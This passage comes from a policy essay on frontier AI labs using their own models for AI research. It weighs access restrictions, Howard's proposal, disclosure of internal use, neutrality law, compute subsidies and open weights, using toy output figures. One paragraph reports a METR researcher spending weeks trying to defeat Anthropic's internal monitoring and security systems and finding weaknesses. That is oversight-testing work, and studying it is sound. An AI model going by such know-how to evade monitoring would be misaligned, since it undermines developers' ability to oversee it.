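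A smaller laboratory could move up the ranking with a brilliant idea, since some discoveries need few chips. Konwinski hopes a shortage of chips will push researchers outside the large companies towards methods those companies have overlooked. But if the laboratory publishes its method, the leader can apply it with 50 times as much computing power.

A laboratory can audit a leader's models without matching the leader's research output. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research as well as experts, at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A small laboratory with 2% of the leader's chips could run 20,000 automated researchers for every million at the leader. That would be too few to win a race, but it would be an enormous team for auditing the leader's models.

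### Howard's proposal

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard objected to arrangements in which a few people keep full access to AI models while everyone else uses a controlled interface. Howard (2026) responded to Fable 5 by proposing the reverse of Anthropic's rule. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but would let all other developers do so. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, adding that it would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

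Howard wants to open up AI research as much as possible, not slow it down. He argued that a company that does want a slowdown, and has the best model, should start with itself. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic, but his claim about the frontier is wrong, because the other developers start behind the leader and the rule doesn't stop them from advancing once they catch up.

Suppose each unit of output improves a developer's best model by one point a month, and the leader starts 24 points ahead of its rival.

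1. The leader works without AI and gains 5 points a month. The rival uses the leader's best model and gains 16.
2. The gap shrinks by 11 points a month, so the rival catches up after about 2.2 months. By then the leader's own staff have already moved the frontier by about 11 points.
3. The rival goes ahead, so it now has to abstain, and the former leader can use the rival's model. The former leader gains 20 points a month and the rival 4, until they change places again.
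4. If they change places often, they stay roughly level. Let *f* be the share of the time that the original leader is in front. Both advance at the same average speed when 5*f* + 20(1 − *f*) = 16*f* + 4(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 16/27, or about 59%. Both then gain about 11 points a month.

In this example, the frontier would advance by 20 points a month if the leader used its own model freely, and by 5 if nobody used AI. Howard's rule nearly halves the 20-point pace. The rule slows progress less if the leader may still use an older model, which his wording seems to allow. If an older model doubles the speed of whichever developer is abstaining, the long-run pace is about 13 points a month.

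Howard's argument about power is stronger, since two developers that alternate in the lead are more equal than a leader and a distant second. Before the two are level, however, the rival does 75% of all the research, almost the same share as the leader does under the restrictive rule. If the rival is also less careful, this is the outcome Anthropic fears.

His rule would also shorten any pause. If the leader stopped all its research while 24 points ahead, a rival would catch up in four months with the fallback, three with the public model, and one and a half with the leader's best model. Whether the extra months are worth having depends on what the leader does with them.

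The rule would be hard to apply. Different tests rank models differently, and outsiders may not have seen a developer's best model. A company could hide its best model, or keep it just below the top of the ranking, so that it could continue using it. Somebody would also have to check that thousands of employees weren't using the forbidden model for research. On the other hand, a company that couldn't use its own best model for research would have less reason to build one, so the rule might slow progress in a way that isn't included in the calculation.

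### Disclosure of internal use

Outsiders can't judge any of these rules well without knowing how developers use AI themselves. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose information about the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally. Developers would have to explain how those models' abilities differ from those of public models, how long the models work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior those employees are. These access details could reveal whether access had narrowed to a few executives, one of the dangers Forethought described.

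California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already deal with internal use, but Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests two measures for a standard: how autonomously AI agents carry out research tasks, and what they can do without a person's approval, starting with how much computing power they may use on experiments of their own choosing.

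Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. This breakdown would help settle whether chips or researchers limit progress, and therefore how much a customer gains from a better model. They would apply the strictest reporting rules to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold.

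Disclosure can make a race between AI companies worse. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and auditors in confidence. This is sensible, but customers must then rely on those regulators and auditors to act on what they learn.

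Documents also have limits as evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A written description of those systems would probably not have revealed them. Disclosure is more useful when outsiders can test what the company has disclosed, which requires access.

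### Other ways to reduce the imbalance

A government could limit the access gap directly by requiring the leader either to give every developer its internal model or to use only its public model. Under the first rule, the leader's output would be 20, the rival's 16 and the small laboratory's 0.4. Under the second, the outputs would be 10, 8 and 0.2. In both cases the leader is 1.25 times as productive as the rival, as when nobody uses AI, because they differ only in computing power. But the frontier moves twice as fast under the first rule. Somebody who fears only concentration could accept either rule, while somebody who also fears a race should prefer to hold the leader back. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a mild way to do so.

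A law could produce the first result through competition policy. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) sets out the Vanderbilt proposal, which would bar AI providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers, including in favor of their own uses. Ramzanali and Rajan wrote it in January 2026 to protect applications such as Windsurf. If a court applied it to AI research, Anthropic might have to offer a rival the same research tool as its own staff. The proposal allows exceptions for security risks and for the AI efforts of adversarial nations. Anthropic could therefore still refuse Alibaba, and would probably argue that a careless American rival is a security risk too.

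Ramzanali and Rajan also answer the argument that competition will solve the problem because the lead keeps changing hands. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each temporary leader exploits its customers during the months it is ahead. They add that the lead might stop changing hands if models became better at improving themselves than people are at improving them.

Any government power to slow some developers is itself risky. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favours. A rule that treats all developers above a threshold alike is harder to misuse this way than one that lets officials choose which developers to slow.

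Subsidised computing power would do more for small laboratories than better models would. With 1 unit of computing power instead of 0.1, the small laboratory could use the public model to produce 2 units of output, a quarter of the rival's. To match that output with its original chips, it would need a model that made research 20 times as fast. Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a "research commons", where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and the best available models. He concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. The small laboratory would produce only 1.5 units if Anthropic's classifiers kept sending its work to the fallback, so a government that paid for the chips would benefit from negotiating access at the same time.

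Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert instead argued from the Fable episode that researchers need models they can trust, modify and control, and that only an open ecosystem will provide them. He doubts that one private company can keep control of AI, because governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open. Ng similarly expects more businesses and countries to invest in open models after seeing how quickly an American company or official can cut off their access.

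An open-weight model limits what a refusal can achieve. If one offers a speed-up of 2, the rival can still use it to produce 8 units of output after Anthropic refuses access to its own model. Nobody can take the open-weight model away from its users, whether they are a university or a careless developer. The rival can also still run 40 times as many copies as the small laboratory.

| Measure | Leader | Rival | Small laboratory | Main weakness |
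|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, with the fallback rule in place | 20 | 6 | 0.15 | Somebody must be able to act on it |
| Leader shares its internal model with all | 20 | 16 | 0.4 | Helps careless developers too |
| Leader uses only the public model for research | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | Hard to verify inside a company |
| Small laboratory gets 1 unit of computing power | 20 | 8 | 2 | Cost |
| Open-weight model as good as the public one | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | Nobody can withdraw it |

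### When each side is right

Restricting a large rival's access has a real safety benefit if the rival is much less careful than the leader. In the example, the public model raises the rival's share of all frontier research from 23% to 28%, and the leader's best model raises it to 44% if both developers use it. If the rival is as careful as the leader, the restriction mainly protects the leader's business, though it may also preserve time for a pause.

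That time is valuable only if the leader would use it for safety. Outsiders can't know in advance whether it would, but they can require the leader to disclose how it uses its models and computing power, and to commit publicly to what it would do with a large lead. Defenders of the restriction need this disclosure more than its critics do, because without it they are asking everyone else to trust the company that benefits.

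If a rival can get almost the same help from another provider or an open-weight model, as seems to be the case in December 2026, restricting its access does little for safety and adds little to the concentration of power. Restrictions would affect both much more if developers began to keep their best models to themselves, and outsiders would then know less about what they were missing.

The critics' argument about concentration is strongest when several developers have similar amounts of computing power. Access can then keep the developers at similar levels, so customers and governments can turn to another if one behaves badly. But if the leader had 20 units of computing power and its rival had 4, equal access would still leave the leader five times as productive. Anyone worried about the leader's power would have to address its advantage in chips.

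The case for giving small laboratories and outside evaluators access is strong under nearly all of these assumptions. Moving one small laboratory from the fallback to the leader's best model adds 0.25 units of output, or about 1% of the total. The risk grows with the number of laboratories given access, since 40 of them have as much computing power as the rival. A laboratory could also pass its access on to a large developer. A provider can reduce both risks by approving particular projects and limiting how much computing power they use. It has less justification for refusing an evaluator who wants to measure how well the provider's own model does AI research.
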